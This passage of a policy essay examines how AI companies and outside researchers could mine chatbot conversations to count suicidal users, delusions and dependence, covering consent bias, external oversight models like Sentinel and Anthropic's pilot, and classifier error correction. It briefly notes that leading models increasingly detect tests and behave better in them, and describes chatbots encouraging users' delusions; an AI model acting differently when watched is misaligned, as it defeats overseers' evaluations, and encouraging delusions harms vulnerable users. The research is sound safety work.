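None of these methods works well at the moment Dana writes her message. The Common Rule requires researchers to minimise undue influence and to give people enough time to consider whether to take part (section 46.116(a)(2)). Someone who is planning to hurt herself is in no state to consider how long a research database should keep her messages, and a consent form would delay the help she needs. Having the companion ask her would be worse still, because she may agree to avoid disappointing it, as she might with a friend.

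Someone who mentions suicide may still be capable of choosing. The Belmont Report recognises that illness can remove a person's capacity partly or temporarily, and recommends reassessing it periodically. It also ties the amount of protection to the study's risk and likely benefit. The sensible course is to ask Dana before any crisis and let her change her mind later. If the company didn't ask beforehand, it could wait until she has recovered and ask before anyone uses the conversation. Similarly, doctors who test treatments on unconscious patients sometimes seek consent afterwards.

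Delusions are harder because they may last for months and affect the decision itself. A user who believes her colleagues are poisoning her may refuse because she thinks the researchers are part of the plot. Another may agree because his chatbot has convinced him that the world must learn of his discovery. The Common Rule allows a legally authorised representative to decide for someone who can't, but a company rarely knows whether a user has one. Under a strict consent view, researchers would have to leave these users out, even though only the company's records are likely to reveal the harm to them.

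For children, US rules normally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement. Asking for a parent's permission is a problem when the child has told a chatbot something she has hidden from her parents, as most of the young people in RAND's survey had. If a girl has written that her father hits her, asking him could put her in danger. The rules let an IRB waive parental permission where it would not protect the child, such as in cases of abuse, provided that the researchers protect the child in some other way. The exemption for de-identified secondary research also applies to children (section 46.104(b)(3)), so a university could study their conversations without asking anyone, as long as it recorded nothing that identified them. Private companies do not have to follow even these rules, and may not know which users are children.

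### What happens when distressed users refuse

The main objection to relying on consent is that it can bias the results. WHO's worry about people opting out of surveillance applies even more strongly here, because the distress researchers want to count may also affect who consents.

Suppose a companion has 100,000 users, and 2,000 of them (2%) are in severe distress. The company asks all users for permission to study their conversations. It gets permission from 60% of the users who are not in distress, but from only 30% of those who are.

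| | In distress | Not in distress | Total | Share in distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 | 2.0% |
| Users who agree | 600 | 58,800 | 59,400 | 1.0% |

The study measures a rate of 1%, half the true rate, although nearly 60,000 people took part and the software made no mistakes. With ten million users and the same pattern of refusal, the measured rate would still be 1%.

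In general, if the true rate is *p* and distressed users agree to take part *r* times as often as others, the measured rate is *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*). This is close to *r* times the true rate when the problem is rare, but the error is proportionately smaller when the problem is common. If 40% of users were lonely and lonely people agreed half as often as others, the study would find 25%. A study could also overestimate the rate, because users who blame a chatbot for harming them may be eager to take part. If distressed users agreed twice as often as others, the measured rate in the first example would be almost 4%.

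Changes in who consents can also distort trends. Suppose the company rewrites its consent request in a kinder tone, and distressed users begin to agree as often as everyone else. The measured rate of distress doubles from 1% to 2%, and the company appears to have made its users worse off, even though it changed only the consent form.

Researchers could correct the figure if they knew *r*, but to measure it directly they would have to study the people who refused and find out how many were in distress. They can make a rough estimate from a survey, or adjust the figure, but only for differences they can observe, such as age.

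The damage is less serious for some questions. If refusal follows the same pattern before and after a change to the chatbot, the comparison is still mostly valid. A true fall from 2% to 1% would appear as a fall from 1% to 0.5%, so the company would correctly conclude that it had halved the problem. Researchers can also learn from volunteers that a harm exists and how it develops over months, but volunteers are a poor basis for estimating how common it is, which a regulator needs to know to compare two companies. Adherents of the consent view can accept this loss and argue that some knowledge is too burdensome to obtain fairly. That position is coherent, but they should admit that incomplete knowledge may harm future users, who never had a say either.

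### Whether users owe their data

Some ethicists argue that people who benefit from research have a duty to contribute to it. In 2013, Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues proposed an ethical framework for a "learning health system", in which hospitals continuously use patients' records to improve care. They thought research ethics drew too sharp a line between treatment and research, since a patient may face as much risk from an untested routine treatment as from a careful study. Their framework mostly sets out what doctors and hospitals owe patients, such as respect and the best care for each of them, but it also obliges patients to contribute to the common purpose of improving care.

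The reason is reciprocity. A patient who takes a drug for high blood pressure benefits from what doctors learned from earlier patients, so it is fair to expect her to help later ones. This duty doesn't require her to join a trial of a risky new drug, and researchers would still need her consent to enroll her. But she has less reason to object if a hospital reviews her records, at little risk to her, to find out which of two common treatments works better.

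The same argument might seem to apply to Dana. If the company learned from an earlier user's conversations to stop encouraging delusions, her companion is safer, and she could be expected to let the company use her conversations to protect the next user.

But the maker of a companion app owes her nothing comparable to what a hospital does. In the framework, she has a duty to the hospital because it owes her the best care it can provide. The app's maker may use what it learns to keep her talking longer, withhold the results from everyone else, or close the app next year. She may already be paying for a subscription. A learning health system benefits patients in general, while a company that keeps its findings internal helps mainly itself.

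A company could narrow the gap by publishing its findings, correcting the faults it discovers, using the data for nothing else and giving users a say in what it studies. Dana might then have a modest duty to let software include her in a count of harms that the companion itself causes. The company should ask her permission before it uses her conversations to study other harms or lets its staff read them.

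## The view that outsiders should control it

A fourth view is that mining is acceptable even without each user's agreement, provided that an outsider chooses the questions, controls access to the data or checks the results. Consent gives Dana a say over her own conversations, but it doesn't let her tell whether the company studied them honestly. A company could ask ten questions about its users and publish only the three answers that made it look good.

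These forms of control prevent different failures. An outsider who chooses the questions can stop a company from avoiding awkward subjects. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent usage reports from two AI companies don't mention erotic content at all, though any study of romantic companions would have to cover it. An outsider who holds the keys decides who may run an analysis, so the company can't quietly repeat it for its advertising staff. An outsider who checks the results can compare the software's labels with real conversations. This check intrudes most on privacy, because someone has to read what users wrote.

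### The case against sole custody

The Center for Humane Technology accepts that sharing conversations puts users' privacy at risk, but argues that leaving them only with AI companies is riskier. Clinicians can't see how a chatbot affects someone over several months, and independent experts can't verify what companies say about safety. Many researchers therefore use simulated conversations, in which a second AI plays the user. Nobody can tell how realistic these are without real conversations to compare them with, and leading models increasingly detect tests and behave better in them.

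The center doesn't try to weigh the two risks, which are hard to compare. A leak could immediately hurt identifiable people, while an undetected fault in a chatbot would harm users who might never learn the cause.

Besides large-scale donation of chat histories, the center proposes a shared query system that would let researchers put the same question to many AI companies and compare the answers. Other researchers have made similar requests. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), recommends that companies pilot larger data-sharing programmes. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests that companies share anonymised reports of harm with researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. The reports would include borderline cases, in which a worrying pattern led to no reported harm,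 because these might reveal early warning signs.

### Questions that travel to the data

One of the center's models is the Sentinel System, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to monitor medicines after it has approved them. In 2007, Congress ordered the agency to build such a system. According to the Sentinel Initiative, the FDA sends a study design to an operations center led by the Harvard Pilgrim Health Care Institute. The operations center sends a program to insurers and health systems, which run it on their own records and return de-identified results, usually as totals, for the operations center to combine for the FDA. The same program works everywhere because the insurers and health systems all store their records in the same format. About 138.7 million people have records that are still growing, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*.

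Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) describes a case that began with a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low. The infant was taking nadolol, one of the heart drugs called beta-blockers, for a growth of blood vessels. The FDA used Sentinel to find out how many children took these drugs and how often their blood sugar fell too low. It weighed the results with other evidence and approved new warnings on the drugs' labels.

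A system like Sentinel could send OpenAI, Luka and Character.AI the same instructions for detecting when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions. A regulator could then compare the companies without receiving anyone's messages. But each company would be reporting on its own product, unlike the insurers in Sentinel, which have little reason to hide bad results because they didn't make the drugs.

Sentinel relies on cooperation. *Sentinel Initiative as a Knowledge Commons* explains that the FDA chose contracts over regulations and had to persuade data holders to join. Each holder can still choose whether to return a query's results, according to Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Protects Privacy & Security*. A chatbot company with the same freedom could withhold its worst figures.

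The FDA may also abandon the decentralized data storage that makes Sentinel attractive as a model for private conversations. FDA officials told industry representatives that the next version, Sentinel 3.0, would hold the data centrally and make it accessible across the agency. In January 2026, the agency announced plans for a temporary contract to keep the current system running (*Intent to Award Sole Source Contract*, 2026).

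### Volunteers and permits

UK Biobank combines outside control with consent. Its volunteers agree to let approved researchers anywhere in the world study their health over time. A similar body for AI companions could hold volunteers' chat histories independently of the companies. Researchers could then follow dependence or delusion as it developed, though the volunteers would still be a biased sample of users.

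Under the European Health Data Space, which the EU established by regulation in 2025, a researcher applies to a public body in a member state for a permit to use health data for a purpose such as research or public health. If the body grants the permit, the holder of the data must supply it. The researcher analyses it in a secure computing environment and may take away only anonymous results. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or to raise someone's insurance premium. People's data is included unless they opt out, which they can do without giving a reason, although member states may override an opt-out for some work in the public interest.

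From March 2029, the regulation as adopted applies these rules to most types of data, including data from wellness apps. But an app counts as a wellness app only if its maker intends it to process health data to inform people about their health or provide care. A companion sold to improve mental wellbeing could qualify, while one sold for friendship might not, even if users told both the same things. Luka could cite its request that Replika users not mention their health as evidence that it never intended to process health data. The regulation also exempts the smallest businesses by default, which may include many makers of companion apps.

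### Anthropic's pilot

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of how people use Claude, which it believes was a first for an AI company. The groups were Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, August 2026).

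Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains the procedure. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation in a sample, such as whether the assistant pushed back on the user. Anthropic's researchers helped with the technical wording, and its lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the final versions. The groups tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection of donated conversations, and could revise them one last time. Anthropic then ran each study on its own servers, using conversations from April and May 2026.

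The outside researchers never saw a conversation from Anthropic's users. They received counts of the multiple-choice answers and, for each group of similar open-ended answers, a description and the group's size. The system dropped any group with too few conversations or users. Anthropic's staff read every remaining description before sharing it, and altered or removed a small share.

| Group | Sample | Subject | Descriptions altered or removed | Conversations affected |
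|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 chats | How people work with Claude | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 chats | How people feel while using it | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 coding sessions | How much time it saves | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question whose results Anthropic withheld entirely, because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions.

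Accounts of what Anthropic removed differ. Anthropic says it shared most of the descriptions of misuse and redacted only those that showed how users got around its safeguards. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in the Stanford paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, that Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, which made up fewer than 5% of the total. If the Stanford account is right, the study's figures leave out misuse altogether. Loose wording may explain the discrepancy, but the discrepancy matters for research on harm because the conversations that break a company's rules may include some of the most harmful.

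The agreements let Anthropic review the groups' work only to check its accuracy and to look for confidential company information, information that could help people break the company's rules, and risks to user privacy. Anthropic asked the groups to correct some descriptions of its method. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company, and Anthropic released the outputs they had received so that others could check their conclusions.

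### What the groups found

Shao and colleagues found that 56% of the Claude conversations with a task they could assess involved something that affected other people, was hard to undo or had serious consequences. The user directed the work in 72% of conversations. About half contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding, and the user tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of those. But users substantially reworked Claude's answers in only 52% of the conversations with the highest stakes, compared with 60% of consequential conversations. The researchers warn that human oversight might be weakening where it matters most.

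Oxford and METR had only early results in August. The Oxford group found that users were more positive when Claude was warm and that they pushed back when it refused or disagreed. METR found signs that newer models save programmers more time. None of the three groups focused on suicidal thoughts, delusion or dependence, so the pilot is better evidence that outsiders can study conversations than that they can measure these harms.

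The Oxford result shows a gap in studies of single conversations. A warm reply may please a lonely user tonight and leave him lonelier in six months, but these studies can't detect that. Anthropic drew a separate random sample for each study, partly because this makes it harder to identify anyone by combining results. Keeping Dana's conversations separate protects her, but it also hides gradual changes in them. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis before supporting the kind of long-term research that the Center for Humane Technology wants.

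The outsiders also couldn't fully check their own results. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten WildChat conversations and revised it until the software's labels all matched their own. A question revised to fit ten conversations may still produce wrong labels for others, and the researchers couldn't compare any labels with the Claude conversations behind them. Anthropic (2026) reports that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data, and it gave the groups guidance on interpreting them. Its own researchers avoid such errors by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do that, because Anthropic would have had to repeat its privacy review each time it shared new results.

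The work was also slow. The partnerships began in February, the groups had about 60 days to analyse their results, and the Stanford paper appeared in November. Anthropic says the programme is hard to expand because of the time and staff it requires. Nine months is acceptable for a study of how people work, but too long for a health department that wants to warn people about contaminated pills this week. A public body could get faster answers by approving a question once and having companies repeat the count every week.

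### Access by invitation

Anthropic chose groups with which it already had relationships, paid to run the studies and made the final decision on what data to share. Critics can reasonably say that the studies were not independent. The Center for Humane Technology describes partnerships between researchers and AI companies as one-off arrangements that require inside contacts. Researchers have to trust that the data are complete, and those who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results. The pilot's agreements protected the groups from censorship, but the groups could still be tempted to choose a safe subject in the hope of being invited to do a second study.

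It made sense for Anthropic to start with trusted partners, because the data are so sensitive and the method is new. The company has since invited other researchers to express interest. It also says its partners pursued research that its own staff would not have thought to design, which supports letting outsiders choose the questions. These are good arguments for a pilot, but a permanent programme would need someone outside the company to select the researchers. Companies could pay into a common fund so that no group depended on the company it was studying.

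OpenAI keeps more control over the outside research it supports. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) invited proposals for studies of AI's economic effects. It offered each project a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant and access to usage data under a confidentiality agreement. It said it would never share conversations. Researchers design and analyse their own studies, but they share interim findings with OpenAI for review and coordinate publication with it. The purposes of the review include "appropriate context", a vaguer standard than any of Anthropic's four grounds. The programme covers household welfare, including how people manage their health, but its focus is economic.

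OpenAI has also let outside organisations examine its safety work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes four groups that evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring systems under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. A similar arrangement could let auditors check a company's count of harms on the company's premises. METR, one of the four, has now worked with both companies. Few groups may have the necessary skills, but a company can more easily influence its assessors if it has few to choose from and they all hope to be invited back.

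Companies that sell companions have given researchers much less access. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) notes that Character.AI offers researchers no automated way to request data. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts donated by Replika and Character.AI users, but kept only 145 after excluding very short conversations and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity. Even access by invitation would be a considerable improvement.

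In Europe, researchers can already get conversations from users instead of from the companies. The GDPR gives people a right to obtain the personal data a company holds about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 people who used this right to request their ChatGPT histories and then donated them. But each user has to request and donate their own history, and someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to do so.

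### More people with access

Outside control can also make privacy worse, because every additional researcher, auditor or official could leak the conversations. Under the theory of contextual integrity, even a trustworthy professor is a new recipient whose access needs its own justification.

How serious this is depends on what the outsiders receive. In Sentinel and the Anthropic pilot, they receive totals and descriptions. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried to identify users from the pilot's outputs and failed. Companies may also have already let many more people see conversations than users realise. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents and real prompts to show that people read ChatGPT users' messages, some of them sensitive, to help improve OpenAI's models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026)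 puts the number of readers in the hundreds. Giving a professor a table of percentages adds little to that exposure, though the existing intrusion doesn't justify a new one.

This reply only partly defends the Center for Humane Technology's position. The Center praises Sentinel because confidential records never leave their holders, but it also says that researchers need, at a minimum, the actual transcripts. These aims conflict unless researchers work in two stages. They could first study transcripts from volunteers to learn how a harm develops and to test the software, then send the tested question to the companies to count cases among all users.

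Supporters of the consent view would still object that a supervisor can't agree on Dana's behalf. For the coding study, Anthropic sampled only people who had let it use their data to improve its models, but that permission falls short of consent to research. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the two studies of chats. An opt-out like the one in the European Health Data Space would give users some say without limiting the study to volunteers.

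### Who would be in charge

Existing authorities have only some of the necessary power. The FDA uses Sentinel to monitor medical products, which generally don't include apps sold for friendship. The FTC can order companies to report what they know about harm, but its 2025 orders didn't require them to look for it. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer, because it lets vetted researchers apply through a national regulator for platforms' internal data to study risks to society. This access covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, so it would miss most companion apps.

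The lack of a suitable authority is a reason to create one rather than leave companies in charge. The FDA had no Sentinel before 2007 either. Congress told the agency to gain access to data on 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012, according to slides from the Sentinel Coordinating Center (2016). A legislature could similarly direct a health agency to choose questions about companions and set a date for the first results. It would also have to compel AI companies to answer, because these companies have more to lose from the results than insurers do.

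Some users would trust a government even less than they trust a company, especially if they had told a chatbot about illegal drugs or their immigration status. The agency should therefore send questions to the companies and receive only totals, so that it has no individual records to pass to the police.

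## Do the counts measure real harm?

A health agency that receives only totals from AI companies has to rely on those totals being accurate, and so does anyone who defends mining as a public-health duty. If the counts are badly wrong, mining intrudes on users' privacy without protecting anybody. A false alarm could even do harm, for instance if it led a company to make its chatbot recite helpline numbers to people who only wanted to talk.

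### OpenAI's estimates

The best-known counts appear in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October of that year.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
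| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some users belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might "change materially" as its definitions, methods and users changed. It explained that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the result.

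Other writers have tended to drop these qualifications. *VERA-MH* (2026), which introduces a safety test for chatbots, describes 1.2 million people a week who "express suicide intent or plan". OpenAI had estimated only the number of users whose conversations contained indicators of *potential* planning or intent.

The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI did not report how often clinicians agreed that a user was suicidal or psychotic, which matters more for the counts.

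OpenAI does not appear to have updated its 0.15% estimate. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share had stayed the same, that would mean about 1.35 million people, but nobody outside the company knows whether it did. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company's first report on teenagers, in October, covered time spent on ChatGPT. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article, teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break.

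Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI's estimates of distress were unflattering, which is some reason to trust them. But the company chose what to measure and when to stop publishing, and an outsider can't tell whether a later count looked worse.

### Rare cases and false alarms

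Even very accurate software can produce a misleading count of something rare. Recall is the share of real cases that the software flags, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. Specificity is the share of people without the problem whom the software does not flag.

Suppose 0.15% of users really are planning suicide, and a program has 90% recall and 99.5% specificity. Among a million users, the results would be:

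| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Everyone else | 4,993 | 993,507 | 998,500 |
| Total | 6,343 | 993,657 | 1,000,000 |

The program flags about 0.63% of users, more than four times the true share, and only about 21% of those flagged are real cases. It wrongly flags only one in 200 people without the problem, but that group is so large that the false alarms far outnumber the real cases.

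These error rates are invented, and OpenAI's must be different. If 0.15% was the share of users its software flagged, the software can't have wrongly flagged more than 0.15% of the people without the problem. Even then, it could have made many mistakes. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if 0.1% of views involve such content and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its detections are false. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It didn't publish its precision or recall, or say whether it had corrected the estimates for errors.

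### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have a standard correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for language models that label text. Let *p* be the true share of cases, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. The share of users that the program flags, *m*, is then

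*m* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

In the example, (0.634% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) gives the true rate of 0.15%. An analyst who knows both error rates exactly can therefore correct a count in which four out of five cases are false.

In practice, analysts have to estimate the error rates, and a small mistake about specificity makes the result badly wrong. Suppose the analyst assumes a specificity of 99.5% but the true figure is 99.4%. The program flags 0.73% of users, and the correction gives about 0.26%, which is nearly three quarters too high. If the true specificity is 99.6%, the correction gives 0.04%. For a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, those two estimates correspond to about 2.1 million and 300,000 people. If the true specificity is 99.7%, the estimate falls below zero.

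A mistake about recall distorts the estimate much less than a mistake about specificity. If the program finds 80% of cases instead of 90%, the corrected estimate is 0.13%. Recall affects only the 1,500 real cases in the table, while specificity affects the other 998,500 people. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their instructions for the labelling software mainly to avoid false positives.

The correction also becomes unstable when a program barely does better than guessing, because *r* − *f* is then close to zero, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. A program is more likely to perform this poorly with a vague category, such as unhealthy dependence, than with an explicit plan for suicide.

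Reviewers could correct the counts by measuring specificity, but to estimate it to within a tenth of a percentage point, they would have to check about 19,000 randomly chosen users without the problem. Even then, the corrected estimate of the problem's prevalence could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.26%.

Checking only the users whom the program has flagged is far more efficient. If reviewers read the conversations of 400 flagged users and found that 21% were real cases, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The analyst could multiply the share of users flagged by this precision, then divide by recall. If recall really was 90%, the true share would lie between about 0.12% and 0.18%. But this method concentrates the intrusion on people like Dana, because reviewers would read the conversations these people would least want a stranger to see.

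Measuring recall is harder, because reviewers have to find the cases that the program missed. In the example, only one in about 6,600 unflagged users is a real case, so a random sample would contain almost none. Dobi and colleagues deal with a similar problem by using a separate model to score content for risk. They sample more heavily from high-scoring content, then weight the results to represent everything users saw.

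Analysts can also narrow the search before they count. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looks for pregnancy and fetal harm in police accounts of road crashes. It applies the correction only within a group of records where such cases are about a thousand times more common than in the whole collection. A companion company could start with users who mention death or self-harm. Suppose that leaves 10,000 of the million users, including 1,350 of the 1,500 real cases. With the same error rates, the program would flag 1,215 real cases and 43 others, so its precision would rise from 21% to 97%.

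That is too optimistic, because the remaining conversations are hard to tell apart. They come from novelists, grieving relatives and students writing about Sylvia Plath, as well as from people in danger. If specificity in this group were 95%, precision would be 74%. That is still a large improvement, but the search would miss anyone who expresses despair in different words.

### Text and diagnosis

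So far, a "real case" has meant one in which a careful reader would agree with the software, which doesn't mean that the user is ill. Someone may describe a suicide plan to test the chatbot's safeguards, or quote a sister's message to ask how to help her. The counts can also miss people. Dana may have told one chatbot about her plan and asked another only for recipes, so the second chatbot's count would miss her. OpenAI's count also leaves out people who only hint, because it requires explicit indicators. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turn to AI in a mental health crisis, cites OpenAI's estimate but still describes overall prevalence as unclear.

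Different definitions can make figures on the same subject look inconsistent. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages with a finding that 72% of teenagers have used chatbots as companions. They suggest the researchers behind such figures may be measuring different things.

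The choice to count by week also matters. If the same people express suicidal intent every week, OpenAI's estimate implies about 1.2 million people a year, but if they are different people each week, it implies more than 60 million. The true number must be somewhere between the two, and it can't be worked out from a weekly percentage. The difference would matter greatly to a health department deciding whether it faced a small group in lasting danger or a much larger one going through a bad week.

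### Summaries that assume the worst

Grouping summaries of conversations, the other method of mining, has its own errors. In guidance for the outside researchers in its 2026 pilot, Anthropic warned that Claude will make a judgment about every conversation if the question requires one. In Anthropic's invented example, a researcher asks for each user's attitude to running, and Claude might decide that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because reading is a sedentary hobby.

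If an analyst asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will report a fault even where there was none, so the results will overstate how often and how seriously things go wrong. Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing conclusions about harm from such questions. An analyst can avoid the problem by allowing the answer "nothing notable", as Anthropic's disempowerment study did with its grade of "none", or by first selecting conversations with a separate program.

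Descriptions of groups can also "assume the worst". Anthropic's instructions encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude tends to mention even minor problems. It may describe ordinary agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", and legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". A group's title tends to reflect its most worrying members. Such descriptions help find harms that would otherwise go unnoticed, but Anthropic says they can't support strong claims about how common those harms are.

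The size of a group isn't much more reliable. Running the software twice on the same conversations produces different groups. It also puts each conversation in only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude's website and app cover several topics. The company recommends fixed categories for measuring frequency. In an earlier check, it found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their group, but it checked only topics. A study of distress would need labels of users' emotional states, and Anthropic has published no accuracy figure for those.

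These mistakes are hard to correct because Anthropic's rules for the tool prevent even its own staff from seeing the conversations. The rules keep an analyst from reading Dana's message, but they also keep him from noticing that the software has mistaken a novelist for someone like her. Tests on public conversations help, but the pilot showed that they don't catch every misleading question.

OpenAI lets people read some users' chats, though Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. A company that already employs people to read messages could have some of them check a random sample of flagged conversations, and then publish the error rate.

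Outsiders can test part of a system without reading anyone's messages by creating their own accounts. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, set up more than a dozen accounts for imaginary teenagers and linked them to parents' accounts. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. These tests concerned alerts to parents, and OpenAI may use different software for its counts, but a regulator could use the same approach to estimate a counting program's recall. Tests like these would reveal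 little about false positives, which depend on what millions of real users write.

### Cause, population and trend

Even a perfectly accurate count would not show whether ChatGPT had made anyone suicidal. About 1% of Americans aged 12 or over report attempting suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in danger for other reasons. Distressed people are also more likely to confide in AI. A high count could mean that the chatbot harms people or that it attracts people who are already suffering, some of whom may be better off for having used it. To tell which, a company would need to compare groups of users, for example by giving a new model to a random half of them. That experiment would raise the same consent problem as Facebook's.

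Users also differ from the wider population. In the RAND survey mentioned earlier, 19.2% of young Americans had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* puts the figure at 25.0% for girls and women, and 27.7% for respondents who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health. A health department that applied a rate from chatbot users to everyone in a county would therefore probably get the county's rate wrong.

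Researchers could adjust the rate of harm counted in conversations if they knew exactly who confides in chatbots, but surveys disagree about how common this is. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 40% of a sample of first-year applied psychology students had used a chatbot for mental health support, compared with 5% in a survey of 428 American students in early 2024.

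Trends are somewhat more reliable than single counts, because an error that stays the same every month largely cancels out when an analyst compares one month with another. But companies keep changing their products and methods. In the example above, an update that lowered the program's specificity from 99.5% to 99.4% would raise the number of flagged users by 16%, even if nothing had changed for the users themselves. Dobi and colleagues treat sudden increases as suspect for this reason. They rerun the labelling software on the same sample and send the most influential cases to human experts. A company could also run its old and new software on the same conversations, but it would have to keep them for longer.

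A new chatbot can also change what people write. If an updated chatbot responds to hints of despair by asking directly whether the user is thinking about suicide, as crisis counsellors do, more users will say yes. The count of explicit statements will then rise even if no more of them are suicidal than before. An error rate that analysts measured on conversations with the old chatbot also may not apply to conversations with the new one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that analysts can reuse the rate only if they assume that the labelling software makes the same errors on both.

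Changes among users can have the same effect. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people now use ChatGPT more often and that its users have become more global and diverse. More frequent use alone can raise a weekly count. If a distressed user mentions suicide in one of every 50 conversations, a program has about a 10% chance of finding her in a week with five conversations and a 33% chance in a week with 20.

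It is also too late to measure ChatGPT's early years in the same way, so nobody can say whether 0.15% was higher or lower than the year before. At first, OpenAI's investigators looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations and did not search conversations for self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

Researchers have had to assume how the rate of self-harm conversations changes over time. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many US conversations about self-harm were handled badly by chatbots. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure to every company's users in both 2024 and 2025, so the threefold growth they found in conversations about self-harm reflects growth in the number of users, not a change in how often users mention it. They inferred the share of bad replies from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations,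 but OpenAI had warned that error rates in those tests don't represent ordinary use. The true number of badly handled conversations could therefore be far below their estimate of 4 million. They were fairly open about the uncertainty, and gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use was growing while each conversation became less risky.

### Google Flu Trends

Google ran into several of these problems with Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008. Its engineers compared 50 million common search terms with the CDC's figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness. They chose 45 terms whose popularity had risen and fallen with the visits, and used them to estimate current flu activity. Google's estimates were ready in about a day, while the CDC's figures took one to two weeks.

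The system underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, and Google revised it. It later overestimated flu, and at one point in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates were about double the CDC's. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. They suspected that Google's changes to its search engine, such as suggesting related searches, had led people to look up flu terms more often. A simple projection from the CDC's slightly older figures was more accurate, and combining it with Google's estimates worked better still. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

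Conversations contain much more information than search terms, so a chatbot company should be able to do better than Google did. But a chatbot influences what its users write far more than a search page does. Google's mistake came to light only because the CDC kept counting visits to doctors, and no agency keeps a similar count of people whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged.

### Measuring the replies instead

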